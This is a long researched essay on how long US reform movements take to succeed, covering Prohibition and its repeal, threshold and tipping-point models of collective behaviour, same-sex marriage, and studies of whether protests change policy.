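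Even people who wanted less drinking took a long time to settle on prohibition. In *Constitutional Blemishes*, Schrad (2007) classified 2,593 magazine articles on alcohol policy from 1890 to 1950. In the 1890s, prohibition got less coverage than alternatives such as the Gothenburg system, a Swedish arrangement in which a local trust ran the liquor shops and gave the profits to public causes. Prohibition became the dominant proposal only in about 1906, so the 93-year count includes a long period when a national ban was one idea among several.

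### The amendment, the income tax and the war

By 1913 nine states had some form of prohibition. The League now wanted a constitutional amendment because it would be hard to undo. A simple majority in Congress could ban liquor by ordinary law, but a later majority could lift the ban, and the League feared the influence of the liquor industry and of immigrants who drank.

The federal government's reliance on liquor taxes had been a major obstacle to prohibition. These taxes supplied 20% to 30% of federal tax revenue in the late nineteenth century, according to Schrad. The National WWI Museum and Memorial's estimate that beer alone supplied 70% of federal revenue around 1900 is much too high and probably comes from a figure that left out customs duties. The Sixteenth Amendment, which the League had supported, let Congress tax incomes from 1913. When opponents warned in 1917 that prohibition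 would cost the government about a third of its revenue, supporters could point to the new tax.

In December 1914 a prohibition amendment won a narrow majority in the House, but not the two-thirds it needed. The 1916 elections brought in many more supporters, and in April 1917 the United States entered the First World War. Using grain to make liquor now looked wasteful, and many leading brewers had German names. The industry was also divided. When Congress banned the distilling of spirits in August 1917 to save grain, the brewers' association insisted that beer was wholesome, unlike hard liquor.

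The Senate approved the amendment on 1 August 1917 by 65 to 20, and the House on 17 December by 282 to 128. In the House, 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans voted for it, a nearly even split that fits the League's strategy of working through both parties. Some Senate opponents had insisted on a seven-year deadline for ratification, expecting too few states to agree in time. Fifteen legislatures ratified in 1918 and 29 more in January 1919.

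Schrad attributes much of the amendment's success to World War I, which he argues made drinking a question of patriotism rather than personal morality and cut debate short. The House discussed the amendment for less than six hours. But the war probably explains when the amendment passed better than why it passed. A majority of the House had voted for a prohibition amendment more than two years before the United States entered the war. In the five years before ratification, 23 states held referendums on state prohibition, and voters in at least 18 of them approved some version of it.

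### Counting both campaigns

The first four counts below end with ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment on 16 January 1919. The others end on 5 December 1933, when the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth.

| Start date | Time taken | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1826, American Temperance Society | 93 years | Organised campaigning against drink |
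| 1851, Maine law | 68 years | Time since the first statewide ban |
| 1895, national Anti-Saloon League | 24 years | The work of the organisation that led the final campaign |
| November 1913, League calls for an amendment | 5 years 2 months | The public demand for a national ban |
| November 1918, Association Against the Prohibition Amendment | 15 years | Organised opposition to the amendment |
| May 1929, Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform | 4 years 6 months | The campaign with a mass membership |
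| November 1932, Democratic landslide | 13 months | The final push |
| February 1933, Congress proposes repeal | 288 days | Ratification by the states |

The League's 24 years and the association's 15 are the most comparable figures, because both count from the founding of the leading organisation. On that basis, repeal came faster than Prohibition, but not dramatically faster.

### The repealers' lost decade

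William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) with some lunch companions the day after the armistice. He objected mainly to the federal government deciding what he considered a local matter. The group formed far too late to stop ratification, so it set out to copy the League by having members pledge to vote only for candidates who supported repeal.

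The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) had little success endorsing congressional candidates. According to Kyvig, it approved 249 candidates in 1922 and 169 in 1924, but the Anti-Saloon League opposed them and a number of them rejected the endorsement. The AAPA claimed 726,000 members in 1926. Dues were a dollar a year, yet it had collected only about $800,000 in five years, so many of those members had probably paid nothing.

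In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, an open critic of Prohibition, who lost to Herbert Hoover by 41% to 58%. Prosperity and Smith's Catholicism both hurt him, but many people took the result as a vote for Prohibition. Repeal looked hopeless in February 1929, less than five years before it happened, when less than a third of the Senate and less than a quarter of the House opposed a bill that increased the penalties for breaking the liquor laws.

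State votes were a better sign of what was coming. In November 1928, 63% of Massachusetts voters asked for repeal, although only 50% supported Smith. In April 1929, 63% of Wisconsin voters chose to drop their state's enforcement law. Magazines had turned even earlier. By 1925, fewer than a third of the articles Schrad studied were favourable to Prohibition. All this came before the stock market crash of October 1929, so the Depression can't have started the shift in opinion.

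### From the crash to the conventions

Politicians had assumed that women, who had won the vote nationally in 1920, would defend Prohibition almost unanimously. Pauline Sabin, a wealthy Republican organiser in New York, at first supported Prohibition for the sake of her two sons, but later concluded that it was teaching children contempt for the law. Twenty-four women met in Chicago in May 1929 to launch the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform (WONPR), with Sabin as chairman.

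The WONPR claimed 300,000 members by April 1931, 1.1 million by the 1932 election and 1.5 million by repeal. Kyvig thinks these numbers are probably somewhat exaggerated. Even so, they put the WONPR well ahead of the AAPA, which reported a peak of 550,000. By December 1931 the WONPR also claimed more members than the WCTU.

The Depression then gave both groups a stronger argument. Prohibitionists had credited the ban for the prosperity of the 1920s, which weakened their case when the economy collapsed. The AAPA argued that legal liquor would bring in over $900 million a year in federal taxes and put people back to work. In polls by the Literary Digest magazine, support for repeal rose from 21% in 1922 to 40% in 1930, when only 30% wanted to keep Prohibition unchanged. The magazine did not use random samples, but a change that large probably reflects a real shift in opinion.

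In 1932 the Democratic platform, as printed by Time, called for repeal and demanded that Congress "immediately propose" an amendment to state conventions. The Republicans hedged. Franklin Roosevelt carried 42 of the 48 states, mainly because of the economy. But both parties' economic plans were vague, while their positions on Prohibition clearly differed, so politicians read the result as a mandate to end Prohibition.

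Kyvig's vote counts show how quickly members of Congress changed sides. On 5 December 1932, before any newly elected members had taken their seats, 272 House members voted for repeal, six short of two-thirds. Nine months earlier, the same House had cast 187 votes against Prohibition, the most until then. In February 1933 the Senate approved a repeal amendment by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121. Of the 19 senators present for both the 1917 and 1933 votes, 13 had switched from supporting Prohibition to opposing it.

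Congress had never sent an amendment to state conventions before, and no law explained how to hold one. Antiprohibition lawyers had drafted a model bill in advance, and 39 states passed convention laws within four months. In most states, voters chose between delegates pledged for and against repeal, so the elections worked as referendums. Nearly 21 million people voted between April and November, and 73% chose repeal. The conventions were mostly a formality, and New Hampshire's took 17 minutes. On 5 December, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify.

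Prohibition had already ended for many drinkers on 7 April, when a new federal law allowed weak beer. But eight states kept statewide bans after December, and the last, Mississippi, kept its ban until 1966.

### Why repeal took less time

The visible harms of Prohibition help explain why opinion turned against it. A survey of 110 daily newspapers found that supporters of Prohibition outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in 1919, but that the two sides were even by 1930. The papers that changed sides cited crime, corruption and the failure of enforcement most often. But Americans had been reading about gangsters and bribed officials for years before Congress acted, so these harms don't explain why repeal came in 1933 rather than earlier.

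Lost tax revenue fits the date of repeal better. Kenkel and Manning (1996) note in *Perspectives on Alcohol Taxation* that the United States has taxed alcohol for most of its history, except during Prohibition. The income tax meant the government could afford to go without that revenue in good times, but doing so became expensive during the Depression.

The size of the likely revenue gain is less certain, because the best-known estimates came from the repeal campaign. In the first week of legal beer, the federal government collected just over $4 million in barrel taxes and licence fees. At that rate, it would have collected about $210 million a year, far below the promised $900 million, but this figure excludes spirits, and most states did not yet allow the beer.

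Revenue was also not the repeal leaders' first priority. In January 1933 a Senate committee proposed ending Prohibition while letting Congress ban saloons. Jouett Shouse, the AAPA's president, said he would rather keep the Eighteenth Amendment than accept continued federal control. Someone who mainly wanted liquor taxes would have had good reason to support the proposal. Members of Congress facing a deficit may have cared more about revenue than Shouse did.

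Prohibitionists blamed repeal on rich men who wanted lower taxes. The charge had some basis, since seven donors, including three du Pont brothers, supplied nearly 29% of the AAPA's income from 1928 to 1932. Irénée du Pont wrote that taxing liquor could save General Motors, in which his family had a large stake, $10 million a year. But the AAPA's total income in the six years before repeal was roughly what the League had spent in a single year near the end of its campaign, so greater spending can't explain why repeal was faster. The donors' connections may have mattered more than their money. John Raskob, an AAPA director, chaired the Democratic National Committee from 1928 to 1932.

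The AAPA's years of failure look more useful in hindsight, because when the Depression came it already had donors, state branches and a research department. Gamson's more durable protest groups could similarly still be around when a crisis arrived. The AAPA's opponents were weaker. Bishop James Cannon, the most prominent prohibitionist, spent the early 1930s defending himself over his stock speculation, campaign finances and private life, and contributions to the League fell sharply.

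Repeal's biggest advantage was probably that it restored the older rule of letting each state set its own alcohol policy. To win the Eighteenth Amendment, campaigners had to persuade three-quarters of the states to accept one policy for the whole country. Repeal needed the same number of states, but they did not have to agree on what would replace Prohibition. People who wanted to keep their own state dry could vote for repeal, as could people who wanted saloons back. Afterwards, by Schrad's count, 15 states set up public liquor monopolies, 25 chose licensing, and the other eight stayed dry.

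Restoring an older rule can take decades. Like the campaign to repeal Prohibition, the campaign to overturn *Roe v. Wade* sought to return a question to the states, but it took 49 years, from the ruling in 1973 to *Dobbs* in 2022. Abortion opponents had no equivalent of the 73% vote for repeal, so the size of the majority probably also affected how long each campaign took.

State ratifying conventions probably made repeal more certain without making it much faster. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) wanted them because rural districts, which it expected to be dry, had too many seats in state legislatures. It calculated that 132 state senators in 13 states could block ratification. But state legislatures still had to pass the laws that set up the conventions, and only five failed to do so. In most states that voted, the areas outside the main cities also had majorities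 for repeal.

The Twenty-first Amendment took 288 days to ratify and the Eighteenth took 395, but much of that gap may come from when state legislatures met. Many did not meet until January 1919, and 29 of them ratified Prohibition that month. In February 1933, more than forty were already in session and could quickly arrange conventions. Shouse estimated that getting the amendment to them before they adjourned could save up to two years.

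American repeal was slow by international standards. Schrad lists nine other countries that adopted national prohibition between 1914 and 1921, including Canada, Norway and Finland. By his dates, their bans lasted a median of six years, compared with 14 in the United States, and only Finland's lasted longer. Some of those bans were wartime measures, which may have been easier to drop. Still, the League had chosen an amendment because it would be hard to reverse, and this probably kept Prohibition in force for several years after public opinion had turned against it.

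## Long delay and sudden change

Like the repeal of Prohibition, same-sex marriage in the United States went from apparent defeat to victory within a few years. California's voters banned it in November 2008, and by June 2015 it was legal nationwide.

In some models of such reversals, people wait for others to act, or hide their views until others speak. Another model attributes the delay to institutions, which can keep a law unchanged while public opinion shifts. Only the first group of models implies that behaviour or open support changes suddenly.

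### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, another has 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

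If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and someone who interviewed both crowds beforehand would find almost no difference between them.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Growth stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people join. When it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does, although the average threshold is still 25.

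Chance also affects when a movement succeeds. Suppose each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a large city where people's thresholds, the number of others who must riot before they join, are evenly spread from 0 to 99. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0. In another 14%, one person does, but nobody has a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds produce one rioter or none. A movement could therefore fail several times and then succeed without anyone having changed their mind, much as in Goldstone's model of protest groups, where the year of a win is due to chance.

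Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned how fragile these outcomes are. In Granovetter's model, people always act once their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko let them make occasional errors, about 3% of the time on average. At the critical standard deviation of thresholds, only a quarter of crowds without errors grew to include nearly everyone. With errors, every crowd of 100 did so within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and brought others to their thresholds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable.

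That result is encouraging for large movements whose members mostly want to act, as long as they keep turning up. It can't be used to estimate how long they would have to wait, because a round in the simulation has no fixed length in days or years.

### People who hide their views

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people may lie about their political views, which he called preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of being on the popular side against the discomfort of betraying their own views. When the opposition looks small, many people who hate the government support it in public. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can lead the angriest of them to switch sides, which makes switching safer for the next group.

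Iran is a strong example of sudden change. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, but the Shah fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired.

If Kuran is right, neither the government nor the opposition can tell how close a change is, because both see only what people say in public. His theory also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once it is safe to complain, people do, and historians can then use those many grievances to explain what happened. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any history in which a long buildup leads neatly to a win.

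The theory should explain reforms in democracies less well. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and democracies regularly hold secret ballots and anonymous polls, so hidden support for a reform ought to show up before the law changes. The theory fits politicians better, since they vote in public. Some members of Congress who switched to supporting repeal in late 1932 had probably disliked Prohibition for years.

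### Policies that hardly move, then move a lot

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed the delay to institutions. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that stay almost fixed for years and then change a great deal. Congress can't attend to every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to specialists who share a view of what the issue is about. Challengers make progress by changing that view, or by taking the issue to a court, a state legislature or some other body that the specialists don't control.

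Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s most coverage presented it as technical progress, and the agency and congressional committee that oversaw it supported the industry. Critics later made safety the issue and took their case to licensing hearings, courts and state regulators, where the industry had less support.

The best evidence comes from budgets. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to many small, unrelated pressures, the yearly percentage changes across programmes would form a bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues examined categories of US federal spending since 1947 and found that most barely changed in a typical year. Moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict, and very large ones were much more common. Researchers have since found the same pattern in several other countries.

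A long delay followed by sudden change could happen without any jump in public pressure. Suppose the gap between a law and what the public wants grows by two points a year, and legislators ignore it until it reaches 30 points and then close it completely. The law would stay the same for 15 years and then move 30 points at once.

Budget data can't show that protest caused any of the large changes, which also include responses to wars and recessions. They do show that long periods of little change followed by a large one are common in government, so a sudden reform can be explained without assuming a sudden change of opinion.

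### The naming experiment

Damon Centola and his colleagues tested the first kind of model directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name.

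The researchers then introduced confederates, who all used the same new name and never gave it up. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and on average 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was the difference between failure and success.

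In the model behind the experiment, people use whichever name they have met most often in roughly their last twelve encounters. If 21% of encounters bring the new name, about one person in 190 will by chance have met it at least seven times out of twelve. At 25%, about one in 70 will. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common for the rest, and above roughly 24% the switching continues until nearly everyone has changed.

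The threshold is not always 25%, as Centola and his colleagues stress. Their *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) show that it rises to 40% if people remember their last hundred encounters and falls below 10% if they like the new name twice as much as the old one.

The experiment is good evidence that a small increase in a committed minority can flip a whole group, but it is a poor guide to how large a minority a political movement needs. The players had no reason to care which name won, and nobody was committed to defending the old one. The confederates did not get tired or go to jail. Once most players had switched, they had no legislature or court to persuade.

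If every supporter counted toward the threshold, the 25% rule would have failed badly on same-sex marriage. In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup that such marriages should be legally valid, yet Congress voted overwhelmingly that year to deny them federal recognition. Most of that 27% were not activists, but it is hard to say who counts as committed outside a laboratory, which makes the rule difficult to use.

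### Later tests and challenges

Other estimates of the critical share range from 3.5% to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). The lowest figure comes from research on mass campaigns against governments, so the range mixes the share of people who join a protest with the share who adopt a convention.

*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* measured the delay before a new behaviour took off in simulated populations of 1,000. The behaviour always took off within 150 time steps when more than 25% of people were committed to it, and never within 50,000 when less than 19% were. The number of people who liked to follow new trends had much effect on the delay only between those two levels. In this model, a minority of fixed size usually wins quickly or not at all. A movement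 that wins after decades has therefore probably grown, or its circumstances have changed.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a situation closer to politics, in which most people come to want the change. They put 1,020 participants into 54 groups, usually of 20. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, but over time their payoffs switched to favour green. Anyone who failed to match a partner paid a penalty, which was largest for the first people to leave the majority.

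The tipping threshold, the share of a group that has to switch before the rest have a reason to follow, is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If b is 14% of p, the threshold is 43%. If b is 40% of p, it is 30%. Simulations predicted that groups would almost always change when the threshold was below 35% and rarely when it was much higher.

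The results were close to this. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that none of the six groups with a 43% threshold changed, even though nearly everyone in them eventually preferred green. Eleven of the twelve groups with thresholds of 30% or 23% did change. When players could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and five of six groups did not change.

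Clear information about what most people preferred made a large difference. Ten of twelve groups with the 43% threshold switched after they received it or held a poll. Faster feedback on what others were doing did not have this effect. So a group can be stuck because its members doubt that others will switch, even when they know roughly what everyone wants.

*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, poses the most serious challenge to political uses of these games. Around the 2020 US election, the researchers formed groups of only Republicans or only Democrats. Once a group had settled on one of two options, they paid some members to switch. The payments were the same whether the options were marked with neutral symbols or with images of a triumphant Trump or a triumphant Biden. With neutral symbols, the change spread far beyond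 the paid members. With the political images, it did not spread at all on average, and the groups stayed divided.

Preferences matter for AI language models too. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeated the naming game with these models and found that the committed minority needed to change a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group. The models favoured some names from the start, and one population switched from a weaker name to a stronger one without any committed minority.

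### Same-sex marriage, 1970 to 2015

VoxEU and *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* use same-sex marriage as an example of a norm that reached a tipping point. The polls and dates only partly fit that description.

In May 1970 Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis. The clerk refused, Minnesota's supreme court ruled against them in 1971, and the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in a single sentence in 1972. Courts in Kentucky and Washington State rejected similar claims in 1973 and 1974. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, 45 years after the Minneapolis application and 22 years after a 1993 ruling in Hawaii made a win look possible. But for much of the first two decades after the application, gay organisations put little effort into marriage.

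In the table, the 1988 figure comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, and the others come from Gallup. The last column shows the number of states where same-sex couples could marry as a result of the event or soon after it.

| Date | Event | National support | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | State courts reject the first claims | No regular poll | 0 |
| May 1993 | Hawaii's supreme court tells the state to justify its ban | 12% in 1988 | 0 |
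| September 1996 | Defense of Marriage Act denies federal recognition | 27% | 0 |
| November 2003 | Massachusetts's highest court rules for same-sex couples | 42% in May 2004 | 1 |
| November 2004 | Eleven states pass bans on one day | 42% | 1 |
| November 2008 | California voters pass a ban | 40% | 2 |
| November 2012 | Voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approve same-sex marriage | 53% | 9 |
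| June 2015 | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | 60% | 50 |

Voters reacted strongly against the early court wins. In 1998, before any same-sex couple had married under the 1993 ruling, Hawaii's voters gave their legislature the power to limit marriage to opposite-sex couples. By May 2012, voters in about thirty states had approved bans. The one clear exception was Arizona, where voters rejected a ban in 2006 but passed a narrower one two years later. The ballots were secret, so preference falsification can't explain the defeats. In most of those states, a majority of voters did oppose same-sex marriage at the time.

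Support for same-sex marriage grew fairly steadily, though faster after 2004. In the General Social Survey, it rose from 12% in 1988 to about 30% in 2004, or roughly one point a year, and then to about 56% in 2014, or between two and three points a year. Gallup's figures are less even, with no increase between 2004 and 2009 and a nine-point rise from 2010 to 2011, though sampling error accounts for some of that. Neither series shows most of the country switching suddenly.

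The law on same-sex marriage changed much faster than public opinion. Between November 2012 and June 2015, support in Gallup's polls rose by seven points while the number of states allowing it rose from 9 to 37, and *Obergefell* then added the other 13. The fastest change came in the autumn of 2014. On 6 October the Supreme Court declined to hear several states' appeals, which let lower-court rulings against their bans stand. The number of states rose from 19 to 35 in under seven weeks, far too quickly for public opinion to have caused the increase.

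Even without the courts, a steady rise in public support could have produced a fairly sudden change in the law. Suppose support varies between states in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of eight points around the national average, and each state changes its law once support passes 50%. When national support rises from 27% to 40%, the share of states with the reform goes from almost none to about 11%. When it rises from 40% to 60%, the share goes from 11% to 89%. No state in this example copies another, and the long delay and the sudden change both come from majority rule.

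In Maine, about 53% of voters rejected a same-sex marriage law in November 2009, and about 53% approved one three years later. Support rose by around two percentage points a year, which was enough to reverse the result.

Tipping models describe the politicians better. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he opposed same-sex marriage, then endorsed it in May 2012. His former adviser David Axelrod later wrote that Obama had hidden his support for political reasons, though Obama disputed this. In the spring of 2013, about a dozen senators announced their support within roughly three weeks. Each announcement probably made the next one safer, since so many senators are unlikely to have changed their minds independently in that time.

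Party loyalty limited the change but did not stop it, although the experiment by Ehret and colleagues might suggest that it would. Gallup found in 2015 that 76% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage. Republican support reached 55% in 2021 but had fallen to 41% by 2025.

The Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* by five votes to four. With one different justice, nationwide same-sex marriage could have come years later even if public opinion had been the same, and no model of crowd behavior would have predicted that delay.

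### What the models predict in advance

After any sudden win, it is easy to say that a threshold had been crossed, and the same explanation would have worked just as well if the win had come ten years later. Kuran more or less concedes this, since his theory implies that the important information is hidden until afterwards.

The models make some predictions that could prove wrong. Granovetter's model fails, or at least becomes uninteresting, if most people act without regard to what others do. David Dozier tested it in 1977 with data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model easily beat ordinary statistical methods when those estimates explained more than half the variation in thresholds, but did worse when they explained less. Granovetter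 warned that some of Dozier's measures could not have been taken beforehand, so this was only partly a forecast.

Andreoni and colleagues have the strongest record, with correct predictions for 96% of their groups. But they knew the tipping threshold because they had set the payoffs themselves, and nobody knows the threshold for a real movement. Baumgartner and Jones predict how the sizes of policy changes are distributed, and a bell curve in the budget data would have contradicted their prediction. They don't claim to predict which policy will change next or when.

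The most successful forecast for same-sex marriage used a simple trend rather than a tipping model. In April 2009 the statistician Nate Silver fitted a trend to past state votes on marriage bans, adjusting for how religious each state was. He estimated that support for bans was falling by just under two points a year, and that by 2012 almost half the states would vote against one. He was too optimistic about Maine in 2009, but he was right that the long run of ballot defeats was nearly over. His model drew on thirty secret ballots, far more data than most movements produce before they win.

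## Whether movements cause reforms or follow public opinion

Nate Silver's trend-based forecast for same-sex marriage did not account for the amount of campaigning. If opinion would have changed anyway, the 45 years from the Minneapolis licence application to *Obergefell* mostly reflect how long that change took, and a much smaller movement might also have won in 2015. But activists may have caused much of the trend, in which case the forecast included their work indirectly.

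Scholars disagree widely about how much movements influence policy, according to Amenta and colleagues. Frances Fox Piven, Frank Baumgartner and Christine Mahoney think movements are generally effective and account for most important political change. Paul Burstein and Marco Giugni think movements seldom matter much compared with other political forces, especially public opinion. Edwin Amenta thinks movements matter under particular political conditions.

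Published research seems to support the view that movements cause reforms. Of the 54 analyses Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 50 found at least one positive link between a movement and a political outcome, and in 45 the link remained after researchers accounted for other explanations. The reviewers rated 18 of the effects as strong and 20 as moderate. But 40 of the 54 analyses looked at a single policy, which researchers may have chosen because the movement seemed to matter there, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no link.

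Groups can also gain from a policy with little campaigning. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the Labor Department's affirmative action rules, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to secure those benefits. White ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion and failed. The time from the start of the first three groups' movements to the rules is therefore a poor measure of how long campaigning takes to change policy.

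Sceptics usually hold public opinion constant and measure what protest adds, which can understate a movement's effect because it leaves out any influence the movement had by changing opinion. Suppose a campaign raises support for a bill by ten points, each point adds one percentage point to the bill's chance of passing, and the marches add two more directly. The campaign has raised the chance by 12 points, but an estimate that holds opinion constant will include only two of them.

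Whether movements cause reforms or follow public opinion depends partly on whether they change that opinion. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) found mixed results. White Southerners in counties that had sit-ins were more supportive of them than those elsewhere. The Occupy protests did not shift opinion, and the nuclear freeze campaign seems to have reduced support for a freeze.

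### Equal employment and environmental law

Burstein's 1985 research on equal employment law tracked public opinion, protest and action in Congress over several decades. Amenta and Polletta cite it as an example of a movement making an issue more important to people without necessarily changing their opinions on it.

Civil rights protests may have done more to determine when Congress acted than to change what most people wanted it to do. A majority of senators voted to end debate on a fair employment bill in 1946, so a good deal of support existed long before Congress banned job discrimination. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48% did, though the figure then fell almost as fast. Congress passed the ban about a year after that peak.

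Jon Agnone, a sociologist at the University of Washington, studied how protest, public opinion and lobbying affected the passage of federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998. According to Grist's *Where does our power originate?*, each protest raised the chance of a new law by 1.2%, and a moderate amount of protest raised the yearly rate of new laws by 9.5%. Public opinion had a smaller effect of its own, and lobbying had little. Protest also amplified the effect of public opinion by reminding legislators that voters cared.

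These percentages are relative increases, and the absolute effects are small. If a bill has a 10% chance of passing this year, one more protest raises it to 10.12%. If the average wait for a law is ten years, a 9.5% higher rate of passage shortens it to about 9.1 years. Agnone's finding is therefore compatible with protest having an effect while other causes account for most of the wait.

The estimates also changed between versions of the analysis. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an earlier version, covering 406 laws passed from 1960 to 1994, in which each protest had an effect of 2.2% and public opinion alone had almost none. Either version could exaggerate the effect of protest, because an event such as an oil spill might both bring out protesters and persuade Congress in the same year. The earlier version also found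 that Congress passed the overwhelming majority of these laws in election years, so a movement that is ready just after an election may have to wait more than a year for reasons unrelated to its strength.

Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) contrast Agnone's account with Giugni's "joint-effect" model, in which a movement needs other conditions, such as public support, to be in its favour at the same time. Early protests for an unpopular cause help a little on Agnone's account, but on Giugni's they achieve almost no policy change until public opinion improves, however long they continue.

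Protest probably influences whether Congress takes up an issue more than whether it passes a law. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found that the environmental movement spurred Congress to take up the movement's issues, and Amenta and colleagues draw the same conclusion from several other studies.

### Rain on the Tea Party

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of protest from that of opinion. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes, the new conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in more than 500 places, attended by between 440,000 and 810,000 people in total. The study compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with drier ones, controlling for how often it normally rained there in April, past elections and the make-up of the population.

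Rain is a much better instrument than the fertility rate, which Williamson used to study campaigns against governments, because whether it rains in a county on a particular Wednesday is unrelated to the county's politics. The differences between wet and dry counties were surprisingly large.

| When | Difference where it did not rain |
|---|---|
| House votes in 2009 | Members scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher on a 100-point conservative scale |
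| 15 April 2010 | Turnout at that year's rallies was roughly double |
| House votes in 2010 | Members scored 3.2 to 4.3 points higher, or about one extra conservative vote in 24 |
| October 2010 | Strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher |
| November 2010 | The Republican share of the House vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher |

The rallies began to affect Congress within the year, and the effects had not faded by the election 19 months later. Democratic members were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire if it was dry in their districts on the day of the rallies.

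The paper's estimate of votes per protester is less certain. Dry weather added roughly 8 protesters and 104 Republican votes for every 10,000 residents, or about 12 votes for each extra protester. This ratio assumes that rain affected the vote only by reducing attendance. But dry rallies also got more newspaper coverage, and because the number of extra protesters is so low, even a small effect of weather on votes by some means other than attendance would inflate the ratio. The paper's nationwide estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes works out at only about seven per protester. It is safer to say that each extra protester added well over one vote.

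Still, this is strong evidence against the view that protest only reveals what people already think, since the weather did not depend on which counties were turning conservative. It is weaker evidence about how long reform takes, because Madestam and colleagues measured votes in Congress, not laws won, and they accept that many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless.

### Fourteen recent movements

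A single successful movement might not be typical. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, tried to cover all the major American protest waves from 2017 to 2022. They identified 14, including the Women's Marches, the 2019 climate strike, the March for Our Lives against gun violence and the protests after police killed George Floyd. They compared the country before and after each wave began, then compared counties with and without protests.

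Protests drew attention only briefly. Twitter posts about the issue returned to normal levels within about ten days, and Google searches within two or three weeks. The share of people who called the issue one of the country's most important problems rose in the first month and returned to normal after three or four months.

Policy views hardly changed in counties with protests. Gethin and Pons could rule out an average change of more than one percentage point, even three years later for the few movements they could follow that long. The first Women's March drew over four million people but had no consistent effect on opinion or voting.

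The George Floyd protests were the exception. Nationally, the share of liberal answers to questions about racial issues rose by about four percentage points, and the share of people who would consider voting for Donald Trump fell by two or three points. Comparisons between counties were much less clear, so Floyd's killing and the news coverage may have changed minds more than the marches did.

A revised version of the paper, Gethin and Pons's *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), also examined the policies that politicians proposed and adopted. Most protests had minimal effects on these too, but the Floyd protests increased legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break rules have more influence than orderly ones, although they found that violence could produce a backlash.

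The 1960s offer some support for both points. Comparisons of counties and news coverage suggest that peaceful Black-led protests pushed civil rights up the national agenda. When protesters started the violence, public concern shifted toward crime and disorder, and politicians who promised law and order benefited. In August 1967, about 41% of Americans called crime and disorder the most important problem. Researchers have also used rainfall here to study the effects of riots, because rain reduces rioting for reasons unrelated to local politics.

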